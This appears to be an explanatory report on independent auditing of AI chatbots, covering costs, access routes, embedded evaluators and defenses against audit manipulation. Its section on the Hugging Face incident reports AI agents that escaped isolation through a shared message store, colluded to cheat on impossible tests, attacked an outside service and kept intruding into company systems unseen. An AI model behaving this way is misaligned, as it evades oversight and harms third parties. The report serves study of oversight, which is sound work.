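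It can also save its markers time by having them check every answer the grader rejects but only a random sample of those it accepts. A grader that is right 97 percent of the time on both acceptable and unacceptable answers would reject about 1,280 of the 10,300 answers. With another 1,000 accepted answers, 100 for each chatbot in each language, the markers would have 2,280 to check, which would take 76 hours instead of 343. The margin of error for each chatbot in each language would be about 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 if people marked every answer.

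### A budget for the audit

The table shows the cost of the whole audit, assuming the charity pays $60 an hour for everyone's time and the prices above for queries and grading. The times are rough assumptions.

| Item | Amount | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions and reference answers | 1,030, at 15 minutes each | 258 | $15,450 |
| Checking the Spanish versions | 1,030, at 5 minutes each | 86 | $5,150 |
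| Queries through APIs | 10,300 answers | – | $144 |
| Asking and marking a sample in the consumer apps | 500 answers, at 4 minutes each | 33 | $2,000 |
| Grader model | 10,300 answers | – | $4 |
| Human checks of the grader | 2,280 answers, at 2 minutes each | 76 | $4,560 |
| Statistics, software setup, report and correspondence with companies | – | 100 | $6,000 |
| Total | | 553 | About $33,300 |

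Queries and grading together make up less than half a percent of the total cost. If people marked every answer, the audit would cost about $49,300, so the automated grader saves about a third. At this scale, the fall in grading prices since January 2025 saves only $3,100.

The fall in the price of grading matters most for auditors who want to repeat a large test often. If the charity asked all its questions every day for ten weeks, as Full Fact did with its 22 questions, it would collect 721,000 answers. Grading them would have cost about $216,000 at the January 2025 price and would cost about $290 now. The queries would cost about $10,000. People would mainly have to check answers that had changed since the day before.

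### Choosing queries more cleverly

Auditors can also save money by asking fewer questions. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method for measuring whether a model is less accurate for one group of people than for another. BAFA starts with a small, balanced set of queries. It then trains two small language models to reproduce the scores collected so far, one while making the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. The true gap probably lies between their two estimates. BAFA then queries the audited model on the items where the two small models disagree most, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

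The researchers measured the gap in AUC, the accuracy measure Dribia used for the Catalan prison tool. They first tested BAFA on a hate speech detector they had deliberately biased. BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced by group. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 1,268 to 7,652. When GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and balanced sampling 1,748. The advantage was much smaller at a looser target of 0.05, where BAFA needed 148 queries and balanced sampling 212.

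For the charity, 1,400 fewer queries at 1.4 cents each would save only about $20. BAFA also needs repeated training on a graphics card, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with few resources. BAFA would not reduce the charity's largest expense, because it assumes that auditors already have the right answer for every item they might query.

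BAFA would be more useful where queries are scarce, for example if a company caps daily requests or a person has to fill in a form for each one. It works with systems that return a score, such as a tenant-screening tool, but would need adapting for a chatbot's written advice. Hartmann and colleagues describe it as a research prototype.

### An AI model as the auditor

Grader models only mark answers to questions someone else chose. In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested whether an AI model could plan and carry out an audit by itself (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*). They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict whether a patient will die or become dependent on others. They made 24 copies of these models and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of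 a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk, for instance at a certain age.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could send invented patients to each model and get predictions back, but had no access to the model's internals or the code that added the flaw. It audited all 32 models three times, in separate sessions, and was not told which ones had flaws. Liu and Yang had already set the rules for judging its reports, and a program applied them. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

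GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96 percent. The three audits of each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95 percent interval from 80 to 99 percent. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The AI agent in AuditBench had much less success with language models. The stroke models were much easier to audit, since they take 25 inputs and return one number, and GPT-6 Astra's instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for.

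False alarms were common. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60 percent failed Liu and Yang's test. Most of these described something present in the model but too small to meet the threshold. The program could not find the other 164 (15 percent of all checkable reports) in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra also reported more problems per audit in models without planted flaws (about 17) than in models with them (10). It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, but an auditor couldn't rely on the order alone, because it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without planted flaws.

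A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. The comparison favors the script, because they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. Even so, an auditor with a specific suspicion may not need an advanced AI model. If the charity suspects that a screening tool rejects tenants over 65, it can test matched applications that differ only in age.

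An AI auditor is most useful for suggesting problems that nobody has thought of. The charity could let it explore a screening tool for a few hours, then use a script to test each suggestion with new queries before a person reads the list. The charity would still have to find out which of the patterns that the tests confirm harm tenants.

### What public computing adds

The charity can grade its answers without a national supercomputer. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced models. Anyone can download and run open-weight models. If one card took ten seconds per answer, it could grade all 10,300 in about 29 hours. Grading 150,000 would take more than 17 days, so an auditor working on that scale might want a larger machine.

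Grading on a computer that the auditor controls also protects privacy. Some audits use tenants' letters, benefit decisions or medical records. An auditor who sends these to a commercial grader gives them to an AI company, possibly the one under audit. Public computing could let small organizations securely grade such material with a larger model than they can run in the office.

Cheaper computing could also let auditors test large open-weight models directly. An auditor who runs such a model can keep the same version for years, ask it any number of questions without an account, and examine its hidden layers. But the results might not hold for a deployed system.

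Public funding would also make auditors less dependent on the companies they test. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, receives computing credits from AI companies it works with. Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes with their own computers and stable funding. The budget above suggests that a charity measuring error rates would gain more from a grant for lawyers and translators than from computing credits. Computing is a bigger obstacle for auditors who want to retrain large models or study their internals.

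In July 2026, NIST announced a national program to which researchers and subject experts could submit original data sets. NIST would test leading AI models on the data and report how they compared. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* says NIST withholds the data from the models' developers. The tenants' charity could contribute its questions as a subject expert, and would then need no computing of its own. But NIST would run the tests, so the charity would have less control over their timing. If NIST tested only the underlying models, the charity would also still have to test the consumer products itself.

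### What stays expensive

Writing the questions and reference answers is the charity's largest expense, and cheaper computing hardly reduces it. An AI model could draft them, but a lawyer would still have to check each one against the statute, because a wrong reference answer would count against every chatbot that answered correctly. If 3 percent of the reference answers were wrong, the charity could report an error rate of nearly 13 percent for a chatbot whose true rate was 10 percent.

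The 15 minutes per question also depends on having a lawyer who knows the local rules. The charity might need someone who understands both a city's eviction procedure and the Spanish words that tenants use for it. A small state with its own language may have only a few such people, and they usually have other work.

A second round would cost less than the first. If a lawyer spent two minutes checking whether each of the 1,030 reference answers was still correct and rewrote a tenth of them, the work would take about 60 hours instead of 258. If the analysis also took half as long and the checks of the grader and the apps stayed the same, the round would cost about $14,000. Repeating the audit every three months would cost the charity about $75,000 in the first year and $55,000 a year after that.

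The time needed for follow-up is harder to predict. If a company disputes 40 of the errors, a lawyer has to reread those answers, and if it says it has fixed a problem, somebody has to test the fix. The charity may also need to warn tenants who have already acted on bad advice. If it spends its whole grant on the first report, it will have nobody to do this work.

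## Who lets auditors in, and on what terms

Even with its questions, its lawyer and its $33,300, the tenants' charity can't run its audit without access to the chatbots. There are five main routes, from using an ordinary account to working inside the company. The more an auditor sees, the more say the company usually has over who may look and what they may publish.

Anyone can open an ordinary account, often for free, and use the deployed system as tenants do. The company can suspend the account, as GAO's undercover testers found, but it has no right to edit the charity's report before publication. A paid API suits larger tests, but the company can cancel the auditor's access or retire a model, and then nobody can repeat the test on the same version.

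Some companies also give selected researchers free credits or early access to models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let the nonprofit evaluator test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what non-public information could appear in the public version.

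| Route | Who can use it | What the auditor sees | Who can end it | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Anyone | The product's answers | The company | Nobody, in most cases |
| Paid API | Anyone who pays | A model's answers, often without the app's tools and filters | The company | Nobody, in most cases |
| Researcher program | People the company selects | Depends on the agreement | The company | Often the company |
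| EU right to data | Researchers who meet legal conditions | Data held by very large platforms and search engines | Regulators | Regulators, to protect confidential data |
| Embedded assessment | Evaluators the company accepts | Internal models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | The company | The company, through redactions |

### Why an API may not match the product

IFPG and Anthropic disagreed about whether answers from an API reflected the Claude that voters use. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, explain how a model's answers can differ from what users see. A supply chain of other components, which different companies may control, sits between a model and its users. Some components, such as a search tool, add information. Others change the model's behavior, bring in facts about the user, remove material or alter how an answer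 looks.

Suppose a tenant asks an app how much notice a landlord must give. The app may add the tenant's city from an earlier chat, fetch a page about local law, and follow a hidden instruction to keep answers short. A filter may then delete a sentence that resembles legal advice. If a charity auditing the app sends the same question through an API, all of these steps may be missing, so the answer could be better or worse than the app's.

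Testing each component separately wouldn't solve the problem, because components affect one another. Neumann and Singh give the hypothetical example of an employer's mental health chatbot. A worker writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The system retrieves the worker's recent messages about deadlines, and another company's software classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response, and the worker ends up with a formal report on file, even though each component might pass its own test. Neumann and Singh don't measure how often such failures happen.

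They also point out that it may be unclear who should fix an error. If a city's housing chatbot runs on one company's model and another company's filter, the charity can prove that the chatbot gives the wrong notice period, but the city may not know which component to fix. An audit of the underlying model alone could miss the error. Errors are even harder to trace in AI agents, because they choose their tools as they work and may handle the same question differently each time.

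### Terms of service and safe harbors

Testing the app that the public uses is the most realistic approach, but it can also be the riskiest for the auditor. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred customers from extracting answers automatically and from bypassing safety measures. A charity that used a script to put 10,300 questions to the ChatGPT app could lose its account. It could instead send them through the API, which is built for automation, but OpenAI could then object that the charity had tested the wrong product.

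*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith, including by attacking them to find weaknesses (red teaming). Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. To keep companies from choosing only friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, and that researchers should be able to appeal a suspension.

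A safe harbor could also protect criminals who claim to be researchers once a company catches them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends protecting only auditors who follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability for harm. Requiring best practices is reasonable for someone who wants to extract weapons information, as GAO did, but it would be a needless barrier for a tenants' group that only asks when a landlord can change the locks.

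The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, contains the closest thing to an adopted safe harbor. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against those evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing users' data. Companies can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. But this chapter concerns large-scale risks such as weapons and loss of control, and the companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so it wouldn't protect a charity that opened an account to test eviction advice.

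The United States has been slower. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, declined to exempt research on AI's trustworthiness from the ban on circumventing digital locks. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbors as a task for policymakers and developers. A charity can reduce its risk by sending few prompts, saving every exchange as it goes, and having several people use their own accounts so that one suspension doesn't end the test.

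### What European law gives researchers and regulators

The EU's Digital Services Act overrides companies' terms in some cases. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Researchers studying the large-scale risks of these services are entitled to collect public data from them. Researchers at nonprofits qualify if they are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data.

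This right is less useful for chatbots than for social media, because a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. A separate right, in use since October 2025, covers data that the public can't see. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which decides whether to order the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, but the regulator decides. Researchers must promise to publish their results free of charge.

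Only people affiliated with a research organization can apply for non-public data, so the tenants' charity would probably need a university partner. The law also covers only designated services. Google Search is one, so researchers could ask for records of the AI summaries above its results. A standalone chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it.

The AI Act gives regulators more access than it gives researchers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. A charity could send the Commission its findings and ask for an investigation, but it has no right to take part in one.

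### Evaluators inside the companies

Brundage and colleagues call tests of publicly accessible products "valuable but insufficient" and want auditors to examine internal records, interview staff and study the models themselves. An outsider can't see how a company protects its models from theft, how its own staff use unreleased systems, or whether it held back an unfavorable result.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, its near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more non-public information and assess the whole organization. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet conduct an audit at the third or fourth level. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research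 and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could benefit from more demand for them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model just before release can be too late, because the model may cause harm while the company is using it internally. The danger may also depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

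In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety-relevant evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine that evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

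Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is weak on one point, because a bank can't remove its examiners. In September, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would generally have to decline the audit. Anthropic later promised not to veto reports, which answers part of this criticism, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

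A company without a veto can still redact most of what a reader would need. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not just the narrow categories it had announced. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

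### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September 2026. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four partners.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work.

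Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and examine selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing and office space. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

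Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can study at least one. Its public findings will cover only released models, which other researchers can already question. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a serious problem in an unreleased model, but the public couldn't know whether it had acted.

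Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI doesn't let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism of these limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Interviews matter, she said, because employees "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,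 and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Few would dispute that the program does not yet meet Altman's promise, since Transluce itself describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program, which OpenAI created voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But if a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline a week before an election, the same delay could leave voters misinformed until it is too late to register.

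### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require breaking into software. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to leave messages in a shared software store and began working together to cheat. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know this was happening.

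OpenAI invited two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
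3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they hide their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The question is fair because the impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, but the answer could also shift some blame from the models to the test.

The agreed scope covered June 26 to July 13. It excluded the use of similar message boards during training since May, the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore describe the attack in detail but not judge whether the company was likely to prevent another.

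The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set, for a total of about 1,300. To check that the set was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript behind each one. It concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Auditors can make a similar check on any records a company supplies, as long as there is a second source to compare them with.

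The main limit was time. If three people worked eight hours on each of the six days, they had less than seven minutes per transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, so the method might have failed if the model had been inclined to protect other copies of itself. Using another company's model for part of the reading would have reduced that risk. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

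METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits, 12 times the cost of the tenants' charity's entire audit. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private version had more than 100, and METR paraphrased others. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. Anthropic also had a broad right to redact METR's later assessment there, but in that case METR lost most of its best evidence. Readers therefore can't infer much from the wording of such a right about how much a company will remove.

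METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. Its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their findings. A charity that audits a model through its own account doesn't need to protect such a relationship.

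### What companies must do in the United States

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that companies signed in September. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, so companies may choose their auditors before knowing all the standards the auditors will apply.

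Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but don't require them to let outside auditors in.

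Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be closer to bank examiners than METR is, because a company could not end their access at will.

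These measures mostly give access to professional auditors and government staff. As described, none would entitle a tenants' association, a prisoners' group or a local newspaper to test a system or choose an auditor's questions. New York City's hiring law has the same gap. A legislature could narrow the gap at little expense by requiring auditors to invite questions from affected groups and publish the answers, and by stopping companies from banning the accounts of people who test public products in good faith.

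### Whether one kind of audit can replace the other

An outside spot check would almost certainly have missed the cause of the Hugging Face attack. The agents were running in an internal test, and the main model among them was not available to the public. Outsiders could see only the damage, and tracing how the agents had organized themselves required OpenAI's transcripts. But Hugging Face's own records supported the date OpenAI gave for the end of the attack.

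Deep access would also be a poor substitute for local knowledge. METR's researchers could read every transcript of a training run without learning that a chatbot gives Scottish voters the English rule on photo ID. The embedded teams at OpenAI are looking for deception and sabotage, and would have little reason under their agreements to ask about Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature. An assessor inside one company also cannot compare its product with four rivals, the way ISD and the broadcasters did.

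Embedded assessors and outside auditors can sometimes check each other's work. Embedded assessors could find out what outsiders can only guess, such as how many people ask about evictions, or whether Claude's API and app give the same voting advice. Transluce may run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, so it could ask to include a charity's questions among them. Outsiders could repeat some of the tests that assessors publish on released models and see whether the results hold in the product people use.

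Spot checks are also harder for a company to stop. If OpenAI did not continue its pilot with Transluce in 2027, Transluce would lose access to the models' raw reasoning and the internal records. The charity could still repeat its eviction questions from any member's account.

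## Whether a company can prepare for or distort a spot check

The tenants' charity can repeat its eviction questions from any member's account, but it may get better answers than other tenants do. The company may have learned the questions in advance, or it may recognize the charity's account and treat it differently. The model may also respond differently because the questions look like a test, even if nobody at the company intended this.

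### Questions that leak

Contamination occurs when test questions enter a model's training data. A model that has seen the questions can repeat remembered answers, so its score no longer measures how well it would handle similar ones. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, where auditors publish their reports. A chatbot with a search tool can find the charity's report and copy the reference answers without any new training. A company can also correct only the errors that the report reveals, which makes the product seem better on other questions than it is.

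In November, *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to detect contamination from a model's outputs alone. The model predicts the next token from the beginning of a document, then does so again with excerpts from three similar documents in the same data set placed before it. The excerpts usually help if the model has never seen the document, because they show what such documents are like, but they tend to interfere with recall if the model has memorized it.

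The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse. In a patent document one model had seen in training, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a 2025 patent document it had not seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09. Only about one prediction in ten changes, so the method saves queries by concentrating on words the document shares with the excerpts. A test of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests.

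On 11 open models, the scores separated data sets the models had been trained on from ones they had not, with an average AUC of 0.95 (chance is 0.5). Three earlier methods that also used only outputs averaged 0.56 to 0.73. For single documents, the new method's AUC was only about 0.74, so it is much better at detecting that a question set has leaked than at identifying which questions did.

The method did not work reliably on five commercial models tested through APIs. Two Claude models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. For Kimi and two DeepSeek models, data sets the developers had probably used scored about the same as data sets from 2026. The method also needs an API feature that lets the user write the start of the model's reply, and some companies have withdrawn that feature. Lau and colleagues caution that outputs alone can't prove that a developer trained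 on particular data. For now, the charity would have to design its audit so that a leak shows up in the results.

### Secrecy and reproducibility

An auditor who never publishes the questions protects them from leaks, but readers have to trust the scoring. ISD and Full Fact published their questions, so companies can see them.

One compromise is to replace some of the questions in each round, for example a third. This limits the effect of a leak on the overall score and keeps some questions for comparison between rounds. Another is to release all the questions after use, which lets critics check each round but makes the old questions a poor measure of accuracy in the next. The best protection is a sealed reserve of extra questions that the auditor doesn't put to any chatbot until a later round, because asking a question also reveals it to the company. Each reserve works only once, however.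 At the rates in the charity's budget, 300 new questions would cost $4,500.

The charity could publish some of its questions and keep the rest sealed. Suppose it writes 600 questions and randomly splits them in half. In January it asks the first 300, finds that a chatbot gets 12 percent wrong, and publishes those questions with their reference answers. In July it asks all 600. The chatbot now gets 4 percent of the published questions wrong, but 11 percent of the sealed ones.

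The margin of error on this 7-point gap is about 4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the questions were divided randomly, the sealed ones are unlikely to be much harder, and a change in housing law would tend to affect both halves equally. The charity should therefore report 11 percent as its estimated error rate for eviction questions in general. If the chatbot had got 4 percent wrong in both halves, the improvement would probably be real. The gap doesn't show that the company cheated, since the chatbot's search tool may have found the January report.

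Readers also need to know that the charity didn't drop or rewrite sealed questions after seeing the answers. In January it could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word. The questions would stay secret only until the charity released the file in July, when anyone could check that the code still matched.

### Auditors whom the company recognizes

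Regulators look for scams in Meta's public library of the ads on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators searched for, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. This made its platforms look cleaner to the regulators than they were. A company can also undermine a study without targeting it, as when Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarization.

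A few altered answers can change the result of a bias audit. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, altering two answers can hide one percentage point of disparity, and altering 20 can hide ten points. Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers may do no better than chance at spotting substituted answers.

The auditor can include verification questions, for which it already knows the system's real answer, perhaps from asking through an ordinary user's account. If the company can't tell these from the other questions, the chance of catching at least one altered answer follows the formula for rare failures, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of answers altered and n is the number of verification questions. With 20 verification questions, the chance is 64 percent if the company alters 20 of 400 answers, but only about 10 percent if it alters two.

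Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions without knowing which answers the auditor will use. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval lets the auditor collect those answers without revealing which ones it chose. To hide a ten-point disparity across 4,000 cases, the company would have to alter about 200 answers instead of 20. Godinot and colleagues prove that this kind of protocol makes detection more likely. A charity, unlike a regulator, could not require a company to take part.

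### Checking answers against what the auditor already knows

An auditor can also look for manipulation with cases whose right answers it already has. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied this check for bias audits. A company that alters answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, so the auditor counts how often the answers disagree with its own records and suspects manipulation if the count is too high. To set this limit, the auditor can train its own models on the same task and see how accurate the best one is.

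The auditor has to keep its records private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if a company knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

Even with private records, the check typically let a dishonest company hide a disparity of 10 to 20 percentage points in simulated audits. The audited models predicted whether people in US census data had jobs, or described photographs of celebrities. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases removed almost all of the disparity a company could hide when the model judged whether a celebrity was smiling, but not in the other tests.

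A company can hide more altered answers when the task is hard, because even an unaltered model makes more mistakes. Suppose the unaltered model would get 15 percent of 1,000 cases wrong, and the auditor accepts up to 20 percent. The company can add 50 errors without exceeding the limit. If the cases cover 500 men and 500 women, those 50 errors could shrink the gap between the two groups' results by 10 percentage points. Doubling the number of cases would also double the number of errors the company could add, so the auditor would gain little.

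The check also misses manipulation that makes the answers more accurate. A company that recognized the tenants' charity would want to give it correct advice about eviction, which would match the lawyer's reference answers. The charity could catch this by sending the same 400 questions from its own account and from members' accounts. If 5 percent of the answers to the charity and 11 percent of the answers to members were wrong, the gap would exceed its margin of error of about 4 points. The accounts should use the same settings and locations, because a chatbot may also tailor its answers to a user's earlier chats.

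### Many auditors, some of them dishonest

Spreading the questions among many people makes an audit harder to recognize, but some of those people might secretly work for the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents AUDITOPUS, a method designed to deal with such participants. It lets organizations such as hospitals, employers and charities audit a model together without sharing sensitive records. Each one tests the model on its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of cases from each of two demographic groups, and the number in each group that received a positive decision. The participants calculate the fairness gap from the combined counts, which is more accurate than averaging their separate estimates because some may have very few cases from one group.

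In Biswas and colleagues' model, the company can't tell audit queries from ordinary ones, so it answers them normally. It cheats through contributors who invent their counts and adjust them each round to bring the overall gap as close to zero as possible. The dishonest contributors don't coordinate, and somebody vets everyone who joins, so nobody can take part under several names.

The audit runs in rounds, and each participant compares a contributor's new counts with the same contributor's earlier ones. An honest contributor draws cases at random from a fixed collection, so its rates should stay roughly constant. A dishonest one has to keep changing its figures to offset the honest reports. AUDITOPUS measures the change in standard deviations:

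z = (s − mp) / √(mp(1 − p))

Here the contributor reports s positive decisions among m new cases, and p is its earlier rate. The method calculates z for the rate in each of the two groups and for the split of cases between them. The new counts get a weight of 1/(1 + S)², where S is the largest of the three absolute values.

Suppose a contributor has so far reported positive decisions for 40 percent of women. If it now reports 60 out of 100, z is about 4.1 and the new counts get 4 percent of their full weight, assuming this z is the largest of the three. If it reports 43 out of 100, z is 0.6 and the weight is 38 percent, so honest reports also lose weight, but much less.

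Biswas and colleagues tested the method on two data sets. In one, a Llama model inferred people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest contributors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. The audit counted a gap of up to 5 points as fair, and the real gap was always larger. The table shows how often the audit wrongly declared the model fair. One standard alternative takes the median of contributors' rates, and another averages the rates after dropping the most extreme.

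| Real gap | No defense | Median | Average without extremes | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 points | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| 6 points | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |
| All three | 97% | 24% | 41% | 3% |

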